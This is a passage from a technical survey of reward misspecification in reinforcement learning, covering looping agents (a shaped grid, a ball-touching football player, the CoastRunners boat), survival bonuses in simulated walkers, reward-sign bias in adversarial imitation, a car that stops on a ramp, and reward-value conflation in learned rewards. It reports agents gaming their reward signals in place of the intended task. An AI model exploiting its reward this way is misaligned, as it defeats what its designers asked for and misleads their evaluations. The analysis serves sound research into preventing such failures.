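*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) reduces the bicycle problem to a 20-by-20 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets a reward for reaching the bottom right corner. An episode ends there or after 10,000 steps. As a hint, the agent gets an extra reward of 1 whenever it chooses to move right or down, and nothing for moving left or up.

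A direct route takes about 40 steps and earns about 40 from the hint. Stepping right and left for the whole episode earns 5,000. They used a discount factor of 0.99, which shrinks the gap a good deal but doesn't close it. Consider an agent on a square next to the goal. Stepping in earns 1 plus the reward for arriving, and nothing afterwards. Stepping back and forth earns

$$0.99+0.99^3+0.99^5+\dots\approx 49.7$$

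so the reward for arriving has to be more than about 49 for the agent to prefer finishing. There may be an even better loop. The hint attaches to the choice of action and not to the movement, so if the grid leaves an agent in place when it walks into a wall, pushing right against the right-hand wall earns 1 at every step. That is worth 100 in total, and the reward for arriving would have to exceed 99.

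In 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the grid agent with this hint got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it had found a loop that yielded reward. This is better evidence than the bicycle example that agents learn to exploit loops, since the bicycle's circles might have been an early habit.

The same kind of hint did less harm in the second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the agent got a reward of 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. Presumably this was because the agent could keep collecting the reward only while it kept the pole up, and the task was to keep the pole up for as long as possible.

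### The football player that stayed by the ball

The football agent is a simpler case, but the evidence for it is thinner. Its designers wanted it to score goals and added a reward for touching the ball. According to Forbes and colleagues, the agent learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly, touching it again and again. They credit the story to the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. That paper's abstract attributes some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that are not differences of potentials. Parr tells the same story and adds that the agent never tried to score. Neither retelling gives the size of the rewards, the length of an episode or a score, so the case illustrates the problem but can't show how easily such an agent goes wrong.

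Here the per-step rewards add up to a count of touches. The agent can collect them in a very short loop by touching the ball, moving back a little and touching it again. Suppose that a goal is worth 1 and a touch only 0.01. An agent that touches the ball ten times a second earns the equivalent of a goal every ten seconds, without getting past any opponents.

A signed difference would also work here. The potential could be 1 while the agent is touching the ball and 0 otherwise. The agent gets 1 for making contact and loses 1 for breaking it, so vibrating sums to zero and the term can never total more than 1. But kicking the ball also breaks contact, so the agent loses 1 whenever it shoots, and the designer has to make sure that the chance of scoring outweighs that loss. The ball's closeness to the opponents' goal might be a better potential, because it rises when the agent does something useful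 with the ball and doesn't change when the agent taps the ball without moving it.

### The boat that never finished the race

In the bicycle and football cases, the designers had added an extra reward to help the agent. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the problem came from a video game's ordinary score. The game, CoastRunners, is a boat race, and most players understand that the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the others. But players earn points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for testing learning systems on racing games.

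The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle, timed so that it hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally. Forbes and colleagues describe the agent as repeatedly crashing into obstacles to cheat the racetrack, but according to OpenAI, the points came from the targets and the crashes were incidental.

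Circling outscored the average human by only 20%, so a finishing bonus worth a fifth of the average human score would have made a typical human race score as much as circling. This fix would be unreliable, though, because the points from circling grow with the time available, while the bonus stays fixed.

The boat's score is harder to repair with a signed difference than the bicycle's. The bicycle undoes its own progress by riding away from the goal, so the reward can penalize that movement. The boat never undoes a hit, because the game puts the target back and the boat keeps its points. A designer could use the number of targets currently down as a potential and deduct a point whenever one reappears. Circling would then sum to zero, but so would hitting any other target that later came back. The boat would lose points for something the game did, and the score would give it very little guidance.

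Two other repairs look better. The designer could reward each target only once per race, which limits the boat to three rewarded hits in the lagoon. The state would then have to record which targets the boat has already hit, and the number of different targets hit would become a proper potential that never falls during a race. Or the designer could ignore the game's score and reward signed distance along the course. A circle in the lagoon would then give no net reward, while a full lap of the course would give a reward equal to its whole length, as with the clockwise lap around the pillar. This second repair is closer to what OpenAI wanted from the game, and it also removes any reason to detour for targets.

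OpenAI proposed more general remedies. The agent could learn by imitating people, most of whom would try to finish the race, or could learn a common-sense idea of racing from many similar games. It could also learn from human feedback, and OpenAI thought that a very small amount might have been enough to stop the circling. That seems plausible if the person judges whole episodes, as OpenAI had in mind, since a boat that spends the race in a lagoon is easy to mark down, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to feedback on single steps.

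### Loops in people's praise

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) examines how people use feedback on single steps, a method that researchers such as Knox and Stone have also used to train robots. Its first example is a dog called Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a path into the house and stay off the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit each time he moves along the path towards the house. If Fido only wants biscuits, he should walk back and forth along the path and never go in.

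Punishing mistakes doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the owner also punishes Fido for stepping into the garden (−1) and praises him for coming out again (+1). Fido can take a step along the path (+1), enter the garden (−1), go back one square among the flowers (0) and step out onto the path where he began (+1). Each piece of feedback is a fair response to what he has just done, including the praise for correcting his mistake, but the loop earns him a total of 1 and he can repeat it.

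Ho and colleagues wanted to know whether people really give feedback like this, and what they mean by it. They compare two kinds of learner. One treats feedback as a quantity to maximise, like the agents in this section so far. The other treats it as a message about which action is correct. This second learner considers the various behaviours that the teacher might be trying to teach, and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each one is given the feedback so far:

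$$P(\pi^*\mid h_t)\propto P(\pi^*)\prod_{i=0}^{t}P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is a possible target behaviour, $h_t$ is the history up to time $t$, and $f_i$ is the feedback for taking action $a_i$ in state $s_i$.

Repeated praise affects a learner that treats it as evidence differently from one that maximises the total. Suppose the first learner starts out thinking that forward and back are equally likely to be correct on some square, and believes that the teacher praises correct actions 90% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time. After one word of praise for going forward, it is 90% sure that forward is correct. After two it is 98.8% sure, and after three 99.9%, so a fourth would teach it almost nothing. The second learner gains as much from the hundredth word of praise as from the first, so it has a reason to return to the square for more.

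Both kinds of learner respond the same way when there is only one choice to teach, such as pressing a particular lever once. Ho and colleagues therefore used tasks in which the learner had to follow a path, where the two respond differently. If people expect the learner to maximise feedback, they should avoid loops in which the feedback adds up to a positive total, or at least remove them once the learner starts exploiting them. They can always do this by giving less positive feedback for the intermediate steps. People who think of feedback as a message would see no harm in such loops and have no reason to remove them.

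In the first of three sets of experiments, people gave feedback on individual actions by virtual dogs. This showed what they considered worth rewarding, but gave little evidence of how their feedback would change as training progressed. A teacher might well start out generous and cut back later. The second set therefore followed a single dog that the experimenters had programmed to improve over time. In the third, participants taught learning algorithms, so their feedback affected the dog's behaviour. Some algorithms maximised the feedback, while others interpreted it as a message. The maximisers included algorithms that learn the value of actions directly from experience and algorithms that plan using a model of the steps and rewards. Any of the maximisers can get stuck repeating a loop of actions that gives positive total reward.

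Across all three sets, people were strongly biased towards using feedback as a message. This is evidence against the idea that trainers create loops only because they haven't yet seen how a learner will respond to them. We can't infer much from it about real dogs, which may tire of biscuits or learn in ways that neither model describes.

It could also help explain why most of the experts Booth and colleagues tested rated actions one at a time, as if the reward were a message. The connection is a guess, because the people Ho and colleagues studied were teaching with praise and punishment rather than writing a reward function, but the resulting fault is the same.

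One response is to change the learner rather than the trainer. An algorithm that interprets praise as information about the action can go into the house once it knows that this is correct. A reward maximiser can do so too if it discounts future reward heavily enough. Suppose that Fido gets 1 for every step towards the house, including the last one through the door, and nothing for steps back. On the square next to the door, going in earns 1. Going back and forth forever earns $\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\dots=\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is less than 1 if γ is below about 0.62, so Fido goes in. But a learner that discounts this heavily looks less than three steps ahead, so it depends on its trainer to judge every step correctly.

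## When does a per-step reward pay for staying alive or for ending early?

A constant reward $b$ at each step adds up to $b$ times the length of the episode, so the agent can change this total only by changing when the episode ends. If $b$ is positive, the agent gains by delaying the end, and if $b$ is negative, it gains by ending the episode sooner. For example, a dog that gets a biscuit for every minute it stays outside can get more biscuits by staying out longer, even if it only lies on the path.

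A constant per-step reward doesn't change which policy is best when every episode lasts equally long, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. It matters when the agent can influence the episode's length, for example by reaching a goal, falling over or, if the agent is a language model rewarded for each reasoning step, writing more steps.

### The break-even point

Suppose that finishing gives a reward of $R$ and ends the episode, while every other step gives $b$. An agent that never finishes collects

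$$b+\gamma b+\gamma^2 b+\dots=\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

so never finishing beats finishing now when $b/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds $R$. With $b=0.1$ and γ = 0.99, the total is 10, which outweighs any finishing reward below 10. A finishing reward of 9 looks safe next to a step reward of 0.1, but it is too small.

The distance to the goal makes no difference to this comparison. An agent that needs $d$ more steps before it can finish collects $b$ on each of them and then $R$, and never finishing beats that by

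$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma}-\left[b\,\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^d R\right]=\gamma^d\left[\frac{b}{1-\gamma}-R\right]$$

The factor $\gamma^d$ changes the size of the gap but not its sign. Without discounting, even a tiny positive $b$ gives the agent a reason to delay finishing until the last step, as with the level reward in the corridor.

Parr suggests that a designer who rewards a cyclist for balancing might avoid trouble by scaling the rewards carefully, but calls this tricky in practice. By the formula, when γ = 0.99 the reward for balancing must be less than a hundredth of the reward for arriving, and when γ = 0.999 it must be less than a thousandth.

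A constant penalty $c$ per step can make failing quickly the best choice. Suppose the agent can either earn a reward of $R$ by reaching a goal $n$ steps away or fail immediately and receive a penalty of $F$. Without discounting, failing gives the higher return when $R-cn<-F$, or $n>(R+F)/c$. With $c=0.1$, $R=10$ and $F=0$, this holds for any goal more than 100 steps away. With discounting, the step penalties add up to at most $c/(1-\gamma)$, so a designer can rule out deliberate failure by setting $F$ above that limit, which is 10 for $c=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$.

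### A grid with two exits

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has a well-known example of both effects, a grid four squares wide and three high. One square is a wall and two are exits, worth +1 and −1. The agent starts in one corner, the +1 exit is in the opposite corner, and the −1 exit is next to the +1 exit in the same column. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, describes the best policy for five cases of the reward for entering an ordinary square.

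| Reward per ordinary square | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Generally head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 and risk slipping into the −1 |
| −0.04 | Prefer the longer, safer route to the +1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk, even if it means bumping into walls many times |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

Each exit has the same reward in every row. The step reward also sets how much risk the agent takes, even if the designer thinks of it as a small incentive to be efficient.

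The top row is easiest to understand from the ordinary corner square next to the −1 exit. If no moves slip, the agent can step straight into the −1 exit for a total of −1, or pass through three ordinary squares to the +1 exit for a total of $3r+1$, where $r$ is the reward per ordinary square. The −1 exit gives the higher total when $r$ is below −2/3.

Gao's example in the bottom row uses no discounting, so a reward of 0.001 per square would be enough to keep the agent inside forever. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives a break-even reward of 0.01 per square.

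### The survival bonus in simulated walking

Designers of simulated walking tasks often add a constant to the per-step reward on purpose. In *Hopper*, a benchmark from the widely used Gymnasium library of environments, a one-legged figure should hop forward. On each step, its reward is its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort, plus a survival bonus of 1 if it is "healthy", which mostly means upright. The episode ends when the figure falls or after 1,000 steps.

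Over an episode, the speed term telescopes to the net distance covered divided by the step length of 0.008 seconds, or 125 per metre. The bonus adds 1 per step. A Hopper that stands still for a whole episode therefore gets almost 1,000, the same as for 8 metres of progress and about a quarter of the benchmark's reward threshold of 3,800.

A Hopper that hops without falling collects the same bonus as one that stands, so the bonus doesn't make standing the best policy. What it does is raise the price of a fall. Suppose that hopping adds 2.8 per step, the speed needed to reach 3,800, and that the Hopper falls with probability $p$ at each step. Hopping beats standing when

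$$\frac{b+2.8}{1-\gamma(1-p)}>\frac{b}{1-\gamma}\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{2.8\,(1-\gamma)}{\gamma b}$$

At γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 1, hopping is worthwhile if the agent falls less than about once in 35 steps. With a bonus of 5, the agent must fall less than about once in 177 steps for hopping to be worthwhile. An agent early in training falls much more often than that, so it has a reason to learn to stand still first and then not to experiment.

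In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tried per-step bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for staying alive on a two-legged walker, with ten training runs for each, and left the bonus out when they tested the results. The default bonus of 1 worked much better than the others. With no bonus, the agent tended to fall forward, which earns some reward for speed before the episode ends. With a bonus of 5, it balanced and never took a step.

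They also recommend treating the time limit differently from a fall. If an algorithm treats both as real endings, it assigns no future reward to a walker still upright at step 1,000, although nothing about the walker's state has changed. Including the expected future reward after a time limit improved their results significantly, especially on two tasks where agents often reached the limit.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), by contrast, subtracted the bonus during training in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. Their method makes random changes to a policy's parameters and moves towards the changes that give the highest returns. They subtracted the standard bonuses because, with them, the method found policies that stood still for a thousand steps. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) reports the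 same problem and uses the same fix for the Humanoid, a two-legged figure with a bonus of 5 per step. Mania and colleagues suspect that the bonus was meant for policies that choose actions at random, because such policies keep moving anyway. The best bonus probably depends on the learning algorithm as well as the body.

The bonus also distorts evaluation. A Humanoid that stands still gets a return of nearly 5,000, and it can exceed 5,000 by falling forward at the very end of the episode. Earlier papers used returns of 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds for success. Mania and colleagues did not consider either threshold a meaningful measure of walking and used 6,000 instead.

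Survival bonuses are still in use. *HuMBLE* (2026), a paper on humanoid movement, adds one to discourage early termination and to keep the total reward positive. Keeping the total positive is sensible because walking rewards usually include several penalties, such as those for effort or collisions. If these outweigh the positive terms at most steps, the agent gets the highest total reward by falling over immediately and ending the episode.

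Rewarding survival can also work well for a while and then fail because of a detail of the simulator. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, rewarded agents flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and usually scored more points in the actual game, which awards points for passing checkpoints. But some agents stayed alive by exploiting a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game clock ran on.

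### When the formula decides how long the episode lasts

In adversarial imitation learning, the choice of reward formula can introduce a survival bonus without the designer noticing. The agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a designer's reward. A second network, the discriminator, is trained alongside the agent to estimate the probability $D$ that a step came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent gets more reward for steps with a higher $D$.

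Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, compare three formulas for turning $D$ into a reward.

| Reward | $D=0.1$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\ln(1-D)$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| $\ln D$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rewards are higher for a step that looks more like the expert's, but they differ in how they affect episode length. The first is never negative, so it favours long episodes whatever the expert did, and the second is never positive, so it favours short ones.

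The paper's smallest example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and on to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Half of the agent's steps and half of the expert's go from 1 to 2, so a perfect discriminator gives that step $D=1/2$. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so it gets $D=2/3$. The step back gets $D=0$ because the expert never takes it. The first formula gives these three steps rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the agent's has a return of 2.44. The expert's route has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73.

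Kostrikov and colleagues then isolated the effect of the reward's sign by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every step. The first formula then gave a constant reward of 0.69, and the demonstrations had no effect. On Hopper, the agent earned a return of around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's return and more than that of an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Standing upright for a full episode of Hopper earns about 1,000, so the agent may have learned little more than that. An imitation method tested only on such tasks could therefore score well while imitating very little.

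The same formula failed when the task was to finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. The agent had 600 demonstrations recorded by people in virtual reality, but with the always-positive reward it never learned to imitate them.

The cause is a zero that nobody chose. When an episode ends, the agent gets nothing from then on, and nothing is worse than a stream of positive rewards and better than a stream of negative ones. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore treat the end as a move into an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves, and let the discriminator assign a reward $r_a$ to being there. The last real step is then worth

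$$r(s_T,a_T)+\gamma r_a+\gamma^2 r_a+\dots=r(s_T,a_T)+\frac{\gamma\,r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

If the discriminator gave the same reward $r$ everywhere, including the absorbing state, every policy would now have a return of $r/(1-\gamma)$, and the agent would have no reason to prefer long or short episodes. Any such preference comes from the demonstrations. If the expert finishes early, it spends much of its time in the absorbing state, so an agent that takes longer looks unlike the expert. If the expert never falls, it never enters the absorbing state, so an agent that falls also looks unlike the expert. With this change, and with the third formula as the reward, the agent quickly learned the arm tasks.

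According to Kostrikov and colleagues, the third formula is not enough by itself. Early in training, the agent is clumsy and the discriminator easily distinguishes its behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode early.

In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) consider a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward for the expert's action and 0 for any other. They find that the agent gains by looping when γ is at least 0.618, the same threshold as for Fido. If other actions get a penalty equal in size to the reward instead of 0, the agent never gains by looping, as with the signed change in the corridor.

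They also point out that all endings lead to the absorbing state, so the discriminator can't use it to tell success from failure. In three of their five small grid worlds, an episode could end in failure, for instance when the agent opened the wrong door or stepped into lava. In those three, agents with the absorbing state succeeded in 26%, 70% and 76% of test episodes. The third formula without an absorbing state reached 91% to 97%, and $\ln D$ reached 83% to 93%. The always-positive formula scored 0% in all three. The comparison rests on three training runs per method and on their own variant of Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm, so it is better evidence of the weakness than of how the methods rank. All five tasks also had a goal to reach, so the comparison gives no evidence about tasks like Hopper.

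In a broader comparison, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) found absorbing states crucial wherever episodes vary in length. Without them, $-\ln(1-D)$ did much better than the other formulas in these environments, which the paper attributes largely to the bias rather than to imitation. Adding absorbing states removed this advantage. The third formula then did best with demonstrations from trained agents, although $-\ln(1-D)$ still did best with human ones.

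The simplest precaution is to make all episodes equally long. *imitation* (2022), which presents a software library for these methods, advises against testing on variable-length tasks because they have confounded earlier evaluations. According to the library's documentation, however, fixed-length episodes slow learning because the agent keeps practising after the outcome is settled, when its actions no longer matter.

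### Average speed instead of short journeys

A step penalty is sometimes the right reward. If a traffic controller loses 1 at each step for every car still on its way, the penalties add up to the total travel time. Pan and colleagues studied what happens when the reward uses average speed instead of travel time.

Their simulation has cars on a highway and cars joining it from a ramp. Most drive according to a standard model of human driving, slowing down when they get too close to the car in front. The agent controls the acceleration of an automated car on the ramp. The intended objective is a short average commute, but the reward at each step is the average speed of the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and left it there.

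The average counts the stopped car as a speed of 0, but the highway cars greatly outnumber it. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway at 30 metres per second and one on the ramp. If merging slows everyone to 28, the average is 28. If the car on the ramp stops, the average is 20 × 30 / 21 ≈ 28.6. A speed can't fall below 0, so a stopped car can only lower the average by a limited amount, whereas its travel time grows for as long as it waits. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which reuses the simulation, notes that the cars behind the stopped car on the ramp are stuck too.

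A separate version of the reward did leave cars out, because it measured speed only near the merge. This version led to worse results on the intended objective.

Pan and colleagues varied their networks' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. With average speed as the reward, larger networks earned more reward but did worse on the intended objective. Performance on that objective dropped suddenly at the size where the networks switched from merging to stopping, which they call a phase transition. In a later test, they sorted 23 networks trained on this reward by performance on the intended objective and labelled 7 of them problematic. Their example of an acceptable network had a single hidden layer of four units. These were tiny networks in a single simulator, so the size at which the behaviour changed has no bearing on larger systems.

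Average speed was also an unusually poor proxy for the intended reward. In most of the paper's settings, the written and intended rewards were positively correlated across episodes, even where hacking occurred. Here they were negatively correlated, so a designer could have caught the problem before training a larger network by comparing the written reward with travel times in some sample episodes.

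## What happens when steps towards a goal are rewarded as if they were the goal?

A state's reward is what the agent gets for being there. Its value is the return the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. Suppose the corridor has no shaping reward, only the 10 for arriving, and γ is 0.9. Square 9 then has a reward of 0 but a value of 10, because the next step reaches the goal. Square 8 has a value of 9, and square 0 about 3.9.

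A shaping reward for closeness to the goal is a rough estimate of value that the designer gives out as reward. The football agent's bonus for touching the ball had the same fault, since a touch has value only if it helps to score. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) call this conflating reward and value, or treating instrumental goals (means) as terminal goals (ends).

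People who judge an agent's behaviour also mix steps towards a goal with the goal itself. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly, so each step has a reward of −1. A person comparing a one-step clip with a two-step clip may well choose the longer one because it leaves the robot nearer the treasure, even though its total reward is lower (−2 against −1). Similarly, a chess player who cares only about winning will often choose the clip in which the opponent loses a queen. A program that assumed the player chose the clip with the higher reward would learn to reward capturing queens.

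### Three states and two actions

Marklund and colleagues use an environment with only three states to show how much damage this can do. In each state, the agent can choose "move" or "stay".

| State | True reward | "Move" leads to | "Stay" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise common state | Common state |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Terminal goal | Instrumental goal |
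| Terminal goal | M | Common state | Common state |

The run never ends, and the designer wants the highest average reward per step. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves needs 100 steps on average to leave the common state, then one step in each of the other two. A round therefore takes 102 steps on average and yields a reward of 999, or 9.79 per step. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal gets −1 per step, the worst possible average.

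In an endless run without discounting, the sum of rewards can grow without limit, so Marklund and colleagues measure value by how far future rewards exceed the best average. Compared with the common state, the instrumental goal's value is 979.4 higher, because an agent already at the instrumental goal avoids a wait of 100 steps, each worth 9.794. The terminal goal's value is 990.2 higher.

They then define conflation. A proxy reward $\hat r$ conflates the true reward $r$ with the value $V_*$ if

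$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

for some positive $c$, some constant $k$ and some β above 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. The constants $c$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the reward, which can't change the ranking of policies here because no run ever ends.

With β = 0.02 and the common state's value set to 0, the proxy rewards for the three states are 0, 18.6 and 999.8, so the terminal goal still has by far the largest reward.

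| Policy | True average | Proxy average |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 9.79 | 9.98 |
| Go to the instrumental goal and stay | −1 | 18.6 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |

The agent can collect a reward of 18.6 on every step by stopping halfway, while finishing gives it 999.8 only once every 102 steps. In general, stopping halfway gives about βM per step and finishing gives about εM, so stopping gives more reward when β is greater than roughly ε + 1/M, which is 0.011 here.

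Theorem 1 shows that for any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, every policy that is best under the proxy has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof uses ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². For β = 0.02, this requires ε below 0.0067 and M above 22,500. The example meets neither bound and still goes wrong, so the bounds are stricter than necessary.

It is debatable whether a β of 0.02 is "slight". It barely changes the reward for the terminal goal, but it raises the instrumental goal's reward from −1 to 18.6. A designer who inspected that state alone would probably notice the change.

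### Which environments are at risk

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation. The first is that some states have a high reward but the agent can't visit them often. The second is that other states have a high value and can be visited often, but have a reward well below average. The corridor has both properties in an extreme form if the only true reward is the 10 for reaching square 10. Reaching that square ends the episode, so the agent can do it only once, but it can stay on square 9 or return to it any number of times.

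The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper leaves a general version for environments with these two properties to future work. The paper also concedes that its definition of conflation is probably too restrictive for real settings, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value across all states, even if anticipated reward heavily influences it.

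### How learning from choices turns value into reward

In a common form of reward learning, people choose between pairs of short clips, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. The program assumes that people compare the sum of the rewards within each clip, called the partial return. Marklund and Van Roy propose that people instead compare the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the value of the clip's last state:

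$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

Theorem 2 of the later paper works out what happens if people choose in this second way and the program assumes the first. Suppose each clip is a single step, and both clips in a pair start from the same state $s_0$. One ends in $s_1$ and the other in $s_1'$. The reward for $s_0$ cancels, so the person chooses the first clip with probability

$$\sigma\big([r(s_0)+V_*(s_1)]-[r(s_0)+V_*(s_1')]\big)=\sigma\big(V_*(s_1)-V_*(s_1')\big)$$

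where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability. The program tries to explain the same choice as $\sigma(\hat r(s_1)-\hat r(s_1'))$. With unlimited data, the best fit has $\hat r$ equal to $V_*$ plus a constant, provided that the comparisons link all the states together. In the three-state example they can. The common state allows a comparison between remaining there and reaching the instrumental goal, and the instrumental goal allows one between staying and reaching the terminal goal.

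This is full conflation, with β = 1. Theorem 3 adds that in the three-state example, the best policy under this learned reward has a true average of −1 for any ε between 0 and 1, as long as

$$M>\frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

For ε = 0.01, M only has to exceed about 1.01. A terminal goal worth 2 would be enough, so the failure no longer requires an enormous reward.

Single-step clips are the worst case because a person's choices between them depend only on value. Even a program with the right model of the person couldn't recover the reward from those choices without further assumptions. With longer clips, the choices also depend on the rewards along the way, so the program learns some mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too, but Theorem 2 doesn't cover it.

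### The same value, paid as a difference

Rewarding the agent with the value of its current state lets it collect that value again on every step, as it could by waiting on square 9 of the corridor. If the designer instead adds the discounted difference γV(s′) − V(s) to the reward, the added terms telescope and the best policy doesn't change.

In the three-state example, which has no discounting, the plain difference V(s′) − V(s) has the same effect. The agent gets 979.4 for entering the instrumental goal, another 10.8 for going on to the terminal goal, and −990.2 for returning to the common state, so the terms sum to zero over the round. Staying at the instrumental goal earns nothing from the term, so the average reward for staying there remains −1.

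The difference also makes the task much easier to learn. The best action in every state is now the one with the highest immediate reward, so the agent no longer has to look ahead. Moving on from the instrumental goal yields −1 + 10.8 = 9.8, and leaving the terminal goal yields 1,000 − 990.2 = 9.8. A "move" in the common state also yields 9.8 on average, because it has a 1% chance of gaining 979.4.

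### When a program mistakes advantage for reward

Subtracting the best average, 9.8, from each of these rewards gives every best action 0 and every other action a negative number. The result is the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) assume that people judge clips by their total advantage, that is, by how good the decisions in them were. A program that assumes they judge by partial return would then learn the advantage and use it as a reward.

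An exact advantage function is provably a safe reward. The best possible return from any state is 0, and the agent gets it only by always taking a best action, so the best policies are the same as under the true reward, whatever γ is. Using the advantage function as the reward is equivalent to adding the discounted difference γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the true reward, with Φ = V*.

The two models of choice are close, even though this result looks like the opposite of Theorem 2. Without discounting or chance, the advantages in a clip sum to its bootstrapped return minus the value of its first state, so the models agree on any two clips that start in the same state. The results differ largely because Marklund and colleagues let the program assign rewards only to states, so it has to represent value as a level. A reward that depends on the whole step could fit the same choices with the change in value,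 V(s₁) − V(s₀), whose sum over a clip depends only on the first and last states.

A learned advantage is never exact, though, and its errors also add up. Suppose each step in the corridor has a reward of −1. A step forward then has an advantage of 0, and a step back has an advantage of −2 because it wastes two steps. Pacing forward and back sums to −2, which is the actual reward for the two steps, since the values cancel around the loop. If the program overestimates the advantage of every step by 1.5, the loop sums to +1 and an agent that doesn't discount will pace forever. If steps have no penalty, the exact sum is 0, and overestimating each step by even 0.001 is enough to make the agent pace forever.

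This error is easy to make because comparing two clips with the same number of steps doesn't determine the constant in the per-step reward. Adding 1.5 to every step, for example, raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted choice unchanged. This undetermined constant acts as a survival bonus if it is positive or a step penalty if it is negative.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 grids of at most ten squares. They generated artificial choices and compared an agent that maximised the sum of the learned function with one that took the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. The two agents performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's sum predicted which agent did better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

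The absorbing state that Kostrikov and colleagues used for imitation is a partial remedy. If some clips continue past the end of an episode, and every step after the end has a reward of 0, a constant added to the other steps no longer cancels. Knox and colleagues found that including such clips moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Without them, the agent that maximised the sum performed poorly. Taking the highest-rated action directly avoids the problem, because a constant can't change which action is rated highest.

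### Stuck on the ladder

The best-known evidence from learned rewards comes from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games, using a reward from a neural network fitted to comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds instead of the game score. New comparisons normally kept arriving during training, but in one test they froze the reward networks from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents got more and more of the learned reward while their game scores collapsed.

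Marklund and colleagues argue that two of these cases show conflation. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. It sometimes jumped and missed, but Marklund and colleagues attribute this to a separate fault, a reward for almost catching the suspect.

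The behaviour fits their account, but the cause may be different. Most of the comparisons in the study came from a program that chose the clip with the higher game score, without anticipating anything, and the frozen networks were apparently trained on these comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploits to imprecise timing. A comparison of two 25-step clips gives little information about which step earned the points, so a network can easily assign some of the reward to the moments just before. Those moments still carry a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly, but not for the reason given in Theorem 2.

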